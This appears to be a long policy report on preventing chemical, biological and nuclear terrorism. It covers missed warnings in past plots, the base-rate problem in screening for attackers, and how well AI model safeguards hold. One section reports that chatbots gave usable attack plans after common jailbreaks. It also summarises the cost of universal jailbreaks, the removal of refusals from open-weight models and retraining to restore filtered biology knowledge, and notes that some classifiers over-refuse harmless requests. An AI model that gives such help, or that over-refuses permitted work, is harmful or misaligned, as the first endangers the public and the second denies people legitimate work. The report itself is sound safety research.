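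Searches can find radioactive goods without starting from a particular suspect. The World Customs Organization ran what it called the first global customs operation against trafficking in radioactive and nuclear material. The operation produced 51 seizure reports, five of which involved radioactivity in goods that officers would not normally suspect, according to World Border Congress' *First of its kind global customs operation uncovers dual threat*. Contaminated goods are a hazard, but they may have nothing to do with terrorism.

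Radioactive material falls out of official control far more often than terrorists use it. Ackerman and Jacome report nearly 400 such incidents involving high-threat material between 1990 and 2010, and say that the number has doubled since. Yet they found only one CBRN event involving a radiological agent between 2012 and the publication of their article in 2018. This is good evidence that few people want such weapons, at least when guns and bombs are easier to use.

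Intelligence services have also learned late of terrorists' interest in nuclear weapons. Before September 11, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have fissile material, though Bergen thinks he had probably bought radioactive waste. The CIA discovered the meeting, which deepened the White House's fears after the attacks. A sketch was far from a weapon, but nobody had arrested the scientist before he offered help.

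### Aum Shinrikyo

Police failed to stop the cult Aum Shinrikyo despite several warnings. Its leader wanted to provoke a war between Japan and the United States and bring down the Japanese government. Between 1990 and 1995 his followers produced the nerve agent sarin and tried unsuccessfully to obtain biological weapons, according to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

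In June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack, cult members released sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died, and an eighth died years later. The police focused on a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. In July, villagers near the cult's compound, in a different prefecture, complained of foul fumes. The police took soil samples there, and in November tests showed a chemical trace of sarin. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, published the finding on New Year's Day 1995.

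By then a detective could have linked the compound to the only sarin attack in Japan's history. The police prepared a large raid after a kidnapping in February gave them a conventional crime to investigate. But the cult heard about the plan and attacked the subway on March 20, hoping to disrupt the raid. The police carried it out two days later.

The police had moved slowly because different prefectural forces covered Matsumoto and the compound, officers were wary of acting against a registered religious organisation, and making sarin was not itself a crime in Japan until parliament banned it that April.

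This case counts against Dahl's argument that the problem is usually a shortage of precise information rather than poor analysis. The police had a chemical trace, a location and a previous attack, but were slow to connect them. A seller's report or an informant would not have helped much unless the police were willing to act on the information. The newspaper story may still have saved lives. After it appeared, the cult destroyed much of its sarin programme, and the sarin it used on the subway was "hastily produced", according to the CISSM review.

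### The anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins gave the authorities almost nothing to detect. He worked at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland, so his evenings there looked like part of his job. Informants, customs detectors and checks on buyers would all have missed him, because he already had the anthrax, knew how to handle it and needed no accomplice.

The letters also misled investigators, because they contained phrases such as "Death to America" and arrived weeks after September 11, which made them seem to come from jihadists. The FBI later began to suspect American scientists and spent years investigating the wrong one, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated.

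Ivins, meanwhile, was one of the experts helping the FBI with its samples. Scientists had to develop new genetic tests before they could compare the spores in the letters with those in laboratory collections, and the tests pointed to a flask in his care. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A scientific panel concluded in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

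Detectives found Ivins only by working back from the attack. Colleagues' concerns, psychological checks on staff with access to pathogens, and tighter control of the stocks could have led to him earlier. These measures target people, but they are more the job of laboratory managers than of the police. Restricting an AI model would have made no difference, because Ivins already had the expertise he needed.

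Sophisticated biological plots are so rare that any assessment of them depends heavily on a few cases. Besides Aum and Ivins, the most prominent is al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan, which the University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* (2019) calls a mildly serious effort that was poorly carried out and had no results. Researchers know about it largely from documents that the US government later declassified. As far as the public record shows, neither a tip nor a sting exposed any of the three plots while it was under way. Three cases prove little, but the reassuring statistics about foiled plots come almost entirely from plots involving chemicals, toxins and ordinary weapons, and may not hold for pathogens.

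### Other attacks nobody saw coming

Some less famous attacks also came without warning. In 2014 a homeless man, Joseph Loris, poured household cleaning products into a government office in Santa Cruz, California, producing a toxic gas that he may not have intended to make. The National Academies regard the incident as proof that the authorities can't identify every threat beforehand. They also discuss the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and injured more than 1,000. The bombers used a conventional explosive, but their leader had seriously considered chemicals and the group had bought some cyanide. Investigators learned of this possible chemical plot only because the bombing had taken place.

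Criminals seem harder to catch in advance than terrorists. START's smaller database of purely criminal CBRN events mostly covers 2014 to 2023, and 48 of its 71 entries (68 per cent) were attacks or attempts, compared with 48 per cent in the main database. Lone individuals were responsible for 87 per cent of the criminal events. One exception was a criminal group in Hawaii that released a toxic fumigant in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. It had access to such chemicals through a pest-control company and burgled competitors for more.

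Part of the difference may reflect incomplete records, because an abandoned poisoning with no political motive is unlikely to make the news. A poisoner with a grudge against an employer may also show no extremism for the police to notice, like START's twelve lone killers. Several of these attackers were insiders who already had access to the chemical.

### What the record leaves out

Most of the cases that the National Academies reviewed have no detailed public account of how the authorities first identified the threat. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep this secret, because explaining how they uncovered one plot might help the next plotter or expose a source. Dahl cites Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, who thought that the known successes were only a small part of the total. If he was right, detective work has prevented more attacks than any database records.

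Officials also have reasons to exaggerate. A Syracuse University project found that only about one in five cases against people whom the American government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 11 had ended in conviction. When the FBI arrested Ryan Chamberlain in California in 2014, prosecutors said that his flat had contained between 1,000 and 2,000 lethal doses of abrin, a plant toxin, but the judge later wrote that they had never had a reliable basis for the claim. Terrorists can also inflate the number of plots. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, claimed a part in at least 30.

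Plots that nobody discovered in advance are a larger problem, because they usually enter the record if they end in an attack but not if the plotter fails and gives up. START's 308 failures and 283 attacks therefore don't mean that the police stop half of all CBRN plots.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people set out to make a chemical or biological weapon. The police stop 35, another 35 attack, and 30 give up unnoticed because the work is too hard. A database would show 70 plots, half of them stopped by the police, though the police actually stopped only 35 per cent of the people who set out. Now suppose AI advice helps ten of the 30 continue instead of giving up, and the police are no better at finding them. There would be ten more attacks, all by people who had never appeared in any record, and the police's past success against known plotters would not have predicted them.

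## Whether rare and determined attackers can be spotted in advance

The ten extra attackers in that example would be new to the police, who would have to pick them out from millions of people not planning an attack. When only a handful of people in a large population are dangerous, even an accurate test will mostly flag harmless people.

### The arithmetic of a rare danger

Suppose an AI company has 200 million users and 20 of them are plotting a mass-casualty attack. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company scans every conversation with software that catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software flags 18 of the 20 plotters, along with about 200,000 harmless people. Only about one in 11,000 flagged users is a plotter.

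Suppose the police then check what each flagged person has been buying, and this check is as accurate as the software. It picks out about 16 of the 18 plotters and 0.1 per cent of the 200,000 innocent people, or 200. About one person in 13 on the new list is a plotter, and a team of detectives could investigate everyone on it.

The list gets that short only if the two tests are independent, meaning that harmless people with suspicious conversations are no more likely than other harmless people to make suspicious purchases. In practice they would be much more likely to. A toxicology student may ask a chatbot about poisons and also buy laboratory chemicals, and a man who admires terrorists may talk about violence and collect knives without ever hurting anyone. If the purchase check wrongly flagged one in ten of the harmless people already flagged for their conversations, 20,000 harmless people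 would stay on the list.

| Test | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 18 | 200,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Conversations, then an independent check of purchases | 16 | 200 | 1 in 13 |
| Conversations, then a check that tends to flag the same people | 16 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

The real base rate may be lower still. Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who studies terrorism, estimates that the West has about three new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people each year. At the invented software's accuracy, screening 100 million people would produce about 100,000 false alarms and catch fewer than three terrorists. Sageman (2021) says in *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate* that most of the people falsely flagged would be open sympathisers who would never turn to violence unless government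 agents entrapped them. Any further test for extremist sympathies would flag the same people again.

In *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) imagined a system that searched bulk data for signs of terrorism. He wrote that the police would have to investigate 270,000 potential plots a day to find one real plot a month, or about eight million leads for each real plot. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed research on the prediction programs that IT firms sell and found similar statistical problems.

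The US Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether models could anticipate terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that nobody had documented a credible way to do it, because nobody can check a model against events that have never happened. JASON thought a first alarm might be tolerable even if it was wrong once a month, provided it only set off a better investigation, but someone would also have to measure how often that investigation was wrong. JASON found almost no discussion of what error rate would be acceptable.

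They also criticised the exercises analysts used for practice. Every game contained a hidden plot, so the players knew there was something to find, whereas in real life there is no plot to find on almost any day. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can also change their behaviour once they learn what the authorities are looking for, so a test that works this year may not work next year.

### What false alarms cost

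The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. If a model wrongly refuses to answer a question, the user loses some time. If a DNA supplier wrongly doubts a customer, the order is late. A mistaken visit from armed police is far more serious. JASON gives the example of China, where the authorities issued more than thirty widely publicised earthquake warnings in the late 1990s, none of them accurate. The evacuations and lost business cost so much that the government began to penalise people for false warnings.

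If the police spent four hours on each of the 200,000 harmless people in the example, the work would take about 440 officers a full year, which a large country could manage. But each officer would handle about 450 cases a year and meet a real plotter roughly once every 25 years. After thousands of harmless cases in a row, officers would probably stop expecting to find anything and might miss a real plotter.

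Wrongful suspicion can also last for years. *Probability and the War on Terror*, a chapter in a book on probability, describes a mother checking in at Minneapolis airport in 2004 with her baby, John Anderson, when an airline employee sternly asked who he was. The chapter reports that John and 15,000 other American travellers were still unable to clear their names when it was published.

Sageman warns that governments harass and sometimes prosecute people wrongly flagged as dangerous, which draws investigators away from real threats. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects to prosecutions built on the theory that everyone with particular political or religious beliefs is a potential terrorist. It argues that these prosecutions leave whole communities feeling unfairly treated and may feed the moral outrage that real terrorists have given as a reason for turning to violence.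 They could also leave the police with less information, since tips and informants helped to expose most of the domestic American plots that Dahl collected.

Attackers remain hard to spot even when the search is narrowed to one community. Sageman argues in *Misunderstanding Terrorism*, according to Uproxx, that profiling Muslim communities would fail even if a government took it to an extreme, because jihadist terrorism is so rare among Muslims.

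Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that searching everyone's records for suspicious patterns would waste money and infringe liberties. They wanted agencies instead to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects. That is a sensible way round the base-rate problem, but it assumes that something has already drawn attention to the suspect.

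### What predicts an interest in CBRN weapons

Researchers have looked for a better profile, which would reduce false alarms. Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, built statistical models from 580 violent organisations active between 1998 and 2007 to estimate each organisation's chance of seeking or using chemical or biological weapons in each year. Groups that had killed more people were more likely to do so, as were groups with more allies or rivals. Ideology mattered less than much of the earlier literature had suggested. Religious ideology helped to explain which groups sought chemical weapons, but did much less to explain which groups used them.

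McCann (2021) gave religion more weight, finding in data from 1990 to 2016 that religious groups were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons. A country's wealth and type of government explained almost nothing. But many earlier findings lost support once he reclassified some groups, for example by counting anti-abortion terrorists as religious, and a predictor that depends on how a researcher labels groups is a shaky basis for deciding whom to watch.

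Ackerman and colleagues tested their models on the organisations used to build them, which is easier than predicting the future, and the models still raised many false alarms. The biological weapons model identified eight of the nine cases in which a group had sought such weapons in a given year, but it flagged 823 cases to do so, and 815 of those were wrong. A stricter setting still identified eight and cut the flags to 104, of which 96 were wrong. The model for groups seeking chemical weapons raised fewer false alarms (48 of its 64 flags) but identified only 16 of 46 real cases. Ackerman and colleagues recommend using such models to shorten the list of groups that deserve attention, and say the models can't pinpoint which groups will act.

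An agency could handle a list of 104 organisations. It could probably handle 823, because the intelligence services of several countries already follow them. Individuals are much harder to spot in advance. There are hundreds of millions of them, and they have no record of past attacks, no allies and no rivals for a predictive model to use.

Many people who turn to these weapons act alone. Lone actors made up 57 per cent of the 163 best-documented perpetrators in the 2014 project, but they account for only 14.2 per cent of events in START's main database. The 2014 project counted each group once, however many attacks it made, and it included ordinary criminals. Criminal motives were the most common overall, which further weakens ideology as a guide to who might attack.

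The 426 named individuals in the project came from more than 50 countries and were aged 14 to 75. The clearest pattern is that 86 per cent were men, but that is almost useless for finding plotters. If one person in ten million is a plotter, the chance that a given man is one is about one in six million.

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that lone actors plotted cruder, smaller and less frequent CBRN attacks than formal organisations did, and for narrower or more personal reasons. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* quotes Lauren Pinson as saying that they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". This evidence is more than a decade old. *An Army of One* also found that lone actors largely matched their ambitions to their abilities, so if AI models raise people's abilities, some lone actors may become more ambitious as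 well.

### What lone actors tell other people

Would-be lone attackers often reveal an intention or motive to someone else, on purpose or by accident, which researchers call leakage. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021) brings together the main studies. Gill and colleagues examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 per cent of cases other people knew of the person's extremist ideology, in 64 per cent family or friends knew that the person intended to commit a terrorist act, and in 58 per cent someone knew specific details of the preparations. Schuurman and colleagues found that 86 per cent of their lone actors had voiced extreme convictions to others. Meloy and Gill found leakage in 85 per cent of 111 cases.

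Paul Gill (2019) later reported a similar figure in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*. In 86.5 per cent of cases, others knew of the person's grievances, extreme ideology and desire to hurt people. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found a lower figure in a European database, where 46 per cent of perpetrators showed outward signs of extremist beliefs or of an intention to act. Part of the gap may come from differences in how much information countries make public.

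People reveal different things to different audiences. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* also examined 31 people convicted in the United States over plots inspired by Islamic State. They tended to express general support in public posts online, but more often shared their intentions and the details of an attack by word of mouth, with people they took for fellow sympathisers. A program that scans public posts would therefore pick up general support, which is the least useful kind of leakage because thousands of harmless sympathisers also produce it. An informant would be more likely to hear about intentions and plans.

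These percentages probably exaggerate how easy lone actors are to find. The people in the samples had attacked or been caught, and a person who talks is easier to catch. The studies also start from known terrorists, so they can't show how many people say similar things but never attack. A warning sign shown by 85 per cent of attackers is of little use on its own if a million other people show it too.

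A relative or friend still has an advantage over any scanning program, because a mother who hears her son talk about killing people is judging one person and can compare what he says with years of his behaviour. But this helps the police only if she reports it. If 64 per cent of plotters reveal their intention to family or friends, and half of those families and friends tell the police, the police hear about 32 per cent of plotters this way. These studies don't measure the share that reports, which could be higher or lower than half.

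### Noticing acts instead of predicting people

JASON distinguishes motive from intent. A grandson deep in debt has a motive to kill his rich grandmother, but no intent until he decides to do it. Millions of people have a motive for violence, but far fewer have decided to commit it, and those who have usually begun to act, such as by buying materials, making threats or looking over a target.

Predicting who will become violent means working from beliefs, moods and personal history, which are common. Police officers who notice a purchase or a threat are working from acts, and some of those acts are rare among harmless people. Suppose one harmless person in 100,000 tries to buy a controlled poison without a licence, and half of the 20 plotters do. Among 200 million people, sellers would report about 2,000 harmless buyers and ten plotters, so one report in 200 would be real. That is over 50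 times better than scanning conversations, though it misses ten plotters out of 20. (The figures are again invented.)

Most successful police work has been of this kind. The New Jersey shop worker saw a video of men firing weapons, Van Crocker was asking for nerve agent, and the customs officer in Washington State was face to face with Ressam. Nobody had predicted from a profile that any of these men would turn violent. An act also gives the police legal grounds to intervene. They can arrest a man for carrying a knife or search a home full of explosives without proving what he would have done next.

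The killing of three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024 shows that warnings can fail to prevent an attack even when they are based on what the attacker has done. A judge-led inquiry found in April 2026 that the attack "could and should have been prevented" if the parents of the teenage attacker, Axel Rudakubana, and state agencies had acted on his well-known fixation on violence, WYSU (2026) reported. People had referred him three times to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism. Officials dismissed the concerns partly because he expressed no clear ideology, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies*. He therefore did not match the kind of person they expected to become a terrorist.

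His actions were much clearer. He bought three machetes and the ingredients for ricin online. In March 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that if officers had considered his history, they would have arrested him and found the ricin materials, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. The police accepted that they had missed an opportunity. The inquiry's chairman also found a "disturbing lack of clarity" about which agency, if any, was in charge, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*.

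An inquiry starts from a known killer, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many other teenagers referred to Prevent had carried a knife and hurt nobody. But an arrest for the knife would have been justified in any of those cases. The main failure in Southport was that the authorities did not act on information they already had, and better prediction would not have fixed that.

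### A plotter who needs no helpers

Supporters of targeting attackers say that determined people leave traces even when they work alone. RUSI argues that lone actors may escape traditional detection methods, which depend on contact with extremist networks, but that their activities and dealings with people around them offer chances to spot them. Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, says investigators usually uncover contacts and leaked intentions that cast doubt on how isolated the person was.

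However, they uncover much of this after the attack, when they have a name and a reason to look. Critics stress that there may be little to see beforehand. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, reports that lone actors are harder to catch than members of groups because they leave few traces, and that research supports the official view of them as the deadliest terrorist threat in the United States. Some attackers are not identified even after the attack. Of the 373 perpetrators in the 2014 project on chemical and biological weapons, 158 remained unidentified, though a few of these may be the same people counted more than once.

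AI strengthens the critics' point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (GNET, 2026), Klempner argues that the most advanced models are beginning to supply the skills that extremists have lacked. Plotters who lack a skill have usually had to recruit someone who has it, and any recruit could become an informant. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which describes AI disasters in the style of insurers' scenarios, imagines a chemical plot that begins with one terrorist and an AI program, so there is no chemist whom police could persuade to inform. The CSIS brief also predicts that AI will let individuals do work that once took several people, and warns that it may help lone actors escape notice.

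A plotter may also confide in a chatbot instead of a friend who might have reported him. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. But chatbot conversations, unlike most spoken ones, can leave a written record. Glazzard and colleagues note in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists who use AI may give advance warning or evidence of what they are doing. Whether that warning reaches anyone in time depends on the company that holds the record and on its rules for referrals, and with an open-weight model there may be no such company.

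For attacks with guns, knives and vehicles, those who favor targeting attackers have the better evidence on advance signs, since most known lone actors gave someone some hint beforehand. Their evidence is weaker for the case critics raise, a capable loner making a biological weapon, because studies of this "leakage" include few people like that, if any. Failing to spot such an attacker would also matter more if the agent were contagious.

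That attacker would still have to prepare and gather materials in ways that a gunman mostly doesn't, which could expose him. JASON suggested that plots with weapons of mass destruction might need so much more planning and material that investigators would be unlikely to confuse them with ordinary plots, though it cautioned that almost no data existed to test this. Preparation also takes time. Of the 63 chemical and biological perpetrators whose start and end dates Ackerman and colleagues could establish, nearly half had been active for a year or more. Keller could hide his plan from his family and run an open-weight model on his own computer, but he would still have to get his materials. If he bought them, the seller might be the only person in a position to notice him.

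## How well model restrictions hold against determined users

Keller wouldn't need to run a model on his own computer if he could get what he wanted from a company's chatbot. Several outside groups tested company chatbots in 2026, and each found some that would help. But most of their questions were about bombs, guns and sabotage, while developers' strongest safeguards cover biology and chemistry.

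### What outside testers got from chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using two of them for a bombing and two for an attack on the power grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, all four produced a feasible plan within 12 hours. In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got past them with common techniques.

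None of the plans the chatbots produced in GAO's test involved a CBRN weapon. The bomb plans aimed at mass casualties and the grid plans at economic harm. The facts in the plans weren't new, but GAO is concerned that the chatbots assembled them in hours, when doing so might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and consultation with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan, so the results can't show whether any of the four is safer than the others. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the test.

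In July, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a broader test, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses of AI to 27 models. Each question was a single message in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal. The models refused 57 per cent outright. In another 15 per cent of cases, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the material anyway. The testers counted an answer as real help if it went beyond what a competent person could collect from the web in a similar time, as the group's director explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). About a third of the answers met that standard.

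Only some of these results concern CBRN weapons. The models refused about 80 per cent of the questions on explosives but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons. Fifteen of the 27 gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. Hadley groups explosives with CBRN weapons in these counts, and his one example is of explosives, so it is unclear how many models would help with a chemical or biological weapon.

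The chemical result is still the most worrying for people who rely on model restrictions. But 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and Claude was among the safest, so the average is a poor guide to how well the filters on the most capable closed models work.

In October the group reported a larger test of more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is strict, because each model was asked hundreds of questions and one such answer counted as a failure just as answering everything would. Still, a single complete answer might be all that some attackers need.

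Late in 2025, other testers posed as people planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the ten chatbots gave usable help in about 75 per cent of their responses and discouraged violence in only 12 per cent. Claude discouraged it in 76 per cent. Hadley thinks a chatbot can do harm by taking a violent plan seriously or easing the user's doubts, even if it withholds every technical detail. If so, discouraging violence may matter as much as withholding instructions, and a filter that looks for dangerous information would miss this kind of harm.

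### The safeguards around biology and chemistry

Anthropic's main protection against CBRN misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that check conversations for dangerous content. The first version checked questions and answers separately. The second version has two stages. The first stage uses little computing power to check the model's internal activity during every exchange, and it passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together and can block the exchange. Because the first stage only passes cases on, it can raise many false alarms without disrupting users.

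Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives these figures for the two versions:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get past it | 4.4 per cent succeeded, against 86 per cent with no classifiers | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 per cent more than without it | 0.05 per cent |
| Added computing cost | 23.7 per cent | About 1 per cent |

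The figures in the first row come from different tests, so they don't measure how much stronger the second version is. The other two rows matter almost as much for policy, because a developer is unlikely to keep a safeguard that is expensive and irritates its customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the second version, reports that the first version's cost and refusals made it hard to use in practice. For a developer spending $1 billion a year on computing, the second version would have cut the added cost from $237 million to about $10 million.

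The 0.05 per cent is an average over a month of ordinary use of one Claude model, and most of that use probably had nothing to do with biology. A biologist may have a very different experience. *BioFirewall* (2026) includes a test in which Claude models were asked to judge biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. A developer that judged its safeguards only by what they stop would prefer Sonnet 5, even though it wrongly refused more than five times as many harmless sequences.

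False alarms are less disruptive when users get a weaker answer instead of none. When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic accepted that this would also affect legitimate researchers because it thought misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. Researchers can therefore keep working after a false alarm, but attackers also get whatever help Opus 5 will give.

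OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. Before the release, SecureBio tested the largest model, Sol, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Sol did better on three of SecureBio's measures than any model it had tested before (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). The filters limit what users can get from the model but don't remove its underlying ability, so a user who gets past them has access to nearly everything SecureBio saw.

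### Asking once and asking all week

A refusal stops a person who asks one chatbot once and gives up. Some would-be killers are that careless. Van Crocker, the Tennessee farmhand, talked openly about his plans and would probably have been no subtler with a chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an assistant in terrorism or mass violence, with more than 70 deaths. Those cases don't show how often refusals fail, because failures can end in court while nobody can count the people who gave up.

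Users can retry a blocked request or present it differently. In Tech Against Terrorism's July test, the same technical request got help 17 per cent or 42 per cent of the time, depending on how it was presented. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that detects a subject once will usually detect it again. One answer is also rarely enough to build a weapon. At the same 95 per cent rate, someone who needed ten different answers would need about 200 attempts on average, and the company would have about 190 blocked requests to act on.

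Serious attackers therefore look for a method that works on nearly every question. In July the non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts to estimate the cost of finding one for each of four leading models. It counted a method only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and the subjects included chemical and biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the estimated cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

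This agrees with Anthropic's own results, and it is better evidence because an outside group tested rival models under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the restrictions would hold. The attacker in Karnofsky's threshold has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and so could afford $14,000. However, the $14,000 is a lower bound and assumes that the attacker already has tools like FAR.AI's. FAR.AI also thinks an expert who learned from each failure could find many more weaknesses than its automated test did.

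The gap between companies' safeguards matters more than the strength of the best ones. FAR.AI expects a person whose request is refused to try other models until he finds one with weak safeguards, gives up or attracts attention. All four companies' models were among the most capable available, so someone who left Claude for Grok would not have had to settle for a much less capable model. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type, and that other developers already use defences against it. If so, the companies with weaker safeguards could close much of the gap without new research.

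### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can fix a weak filter the day it learns of the weakness. It can also close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June. The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers when it publishes the weights. People copy the file, change it, run it on their own machines and pass it on, and the developer cannot find out how many copies exist. The developer may release safer versions later, but the old one remains available.

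Users can also remove the refusals from such a model. Tech Against Terrorism found that removing them from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cut the model's safety score from 97 out of 100 to about 3, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The group also counted more than 29,000 pages advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. Hugging Face said it removes content that breaks its rules, but that some of the group's recommendations could harm open research.

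A low safety score only means that a model will answer, and the answer may be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and removing refusals can make a model less capable. The House Homeland Security Committee has described an April demonstration for US lawmakers in which models without safeguards answered questions about making a nuclear bomb, but following those answers would not necessarily have produced one.

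The capability of open-weight models matters more. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model would be if someone tampered with it. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk but still released it.

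A newer test shows a wider gap in carrying out cyberattacks. Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a service on July 16, 2026 and published the parameters eleven days later. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the model on a 32-step cyberattack. According to Hadley, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American systems reached 28.5. The test is weak evidence about biology, where gpt-oss had almost caught up a year earlier. Zhang also notes that in January Moonshot's previous model was better at searching the web than any other model, open or closed.

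The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by six months to a year, averaged over many abilities. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025. If the estimate applies to biology, open-weight models reached a similar level between January and July 2026, and anyone can now use them without OpenAI's filters. This doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because OpenAI's decision was a precaution.

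By the same estimate, open-weight models will match the closed models of July 2026 between January and July 2027. The US rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027. Restrictions on today's best models will delay misuse, but perhaps not quite until the screening rules are in full force.

Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. Hadley accepts their reasoning but points out that an open-weight model without refusals is all of these, and that no company can see what its user does. His reply is strong for ordinary attacks but weaker for the most capable models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so nobody can run it on a home computer. An attacker would need someone to host it, and Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run models without refusals on a large scale. His group has found almost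 no sign of terrorists using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, although private use would be hard to detect.

Hadley values open-weight models because they give governments and small organisations AI that they control, and he does not want to ban them. He wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results, and says he knows of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss study seems to have been such a test, or close to it. It also shows that testing does not necessarily stop a release, because OpenAI found some added risk and still released the models.

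### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that can't protect an open-weight model after release can try to keep it from learning dangerous material by filtering the training data. The filtering affects every copy of the model, and nobody can switch it off. If a user removes the model's refusals, it will answer dangerous questions but still lack the relevant knowledge.

But a user can train a model on data its developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, a biological design model for DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers later trained the model further on such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that can escape immunity. The review concludes that filtering training data is not enough on its own.

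The Evo 2 case also shows what filtering can do. Restoring the missing ability took people who knew which data to collect and how to train a model on them, and the result was only modest. Keller, who has never studied biology, would find that much harder than downloading a model whose refusals someone else had already removed. Filtering therefore works best against the novices whom developers worry about most, but only until a skilled person restores the ability and publishes a version that any novice could download.

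The result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. Evo 2 works with genetic sequences, but a chatbot learns from text, where dangerous facts may appear in thousands of harmless documents. A chatbot can also use what it reads during a conversation. If a filtered model can search the web, or if its user gives it a textbook, it may be able to explain a subject that its developer kept out of its training. The explanation can be useful because filtering doesn't remove the model's general ability to reason about chemistry or biology.

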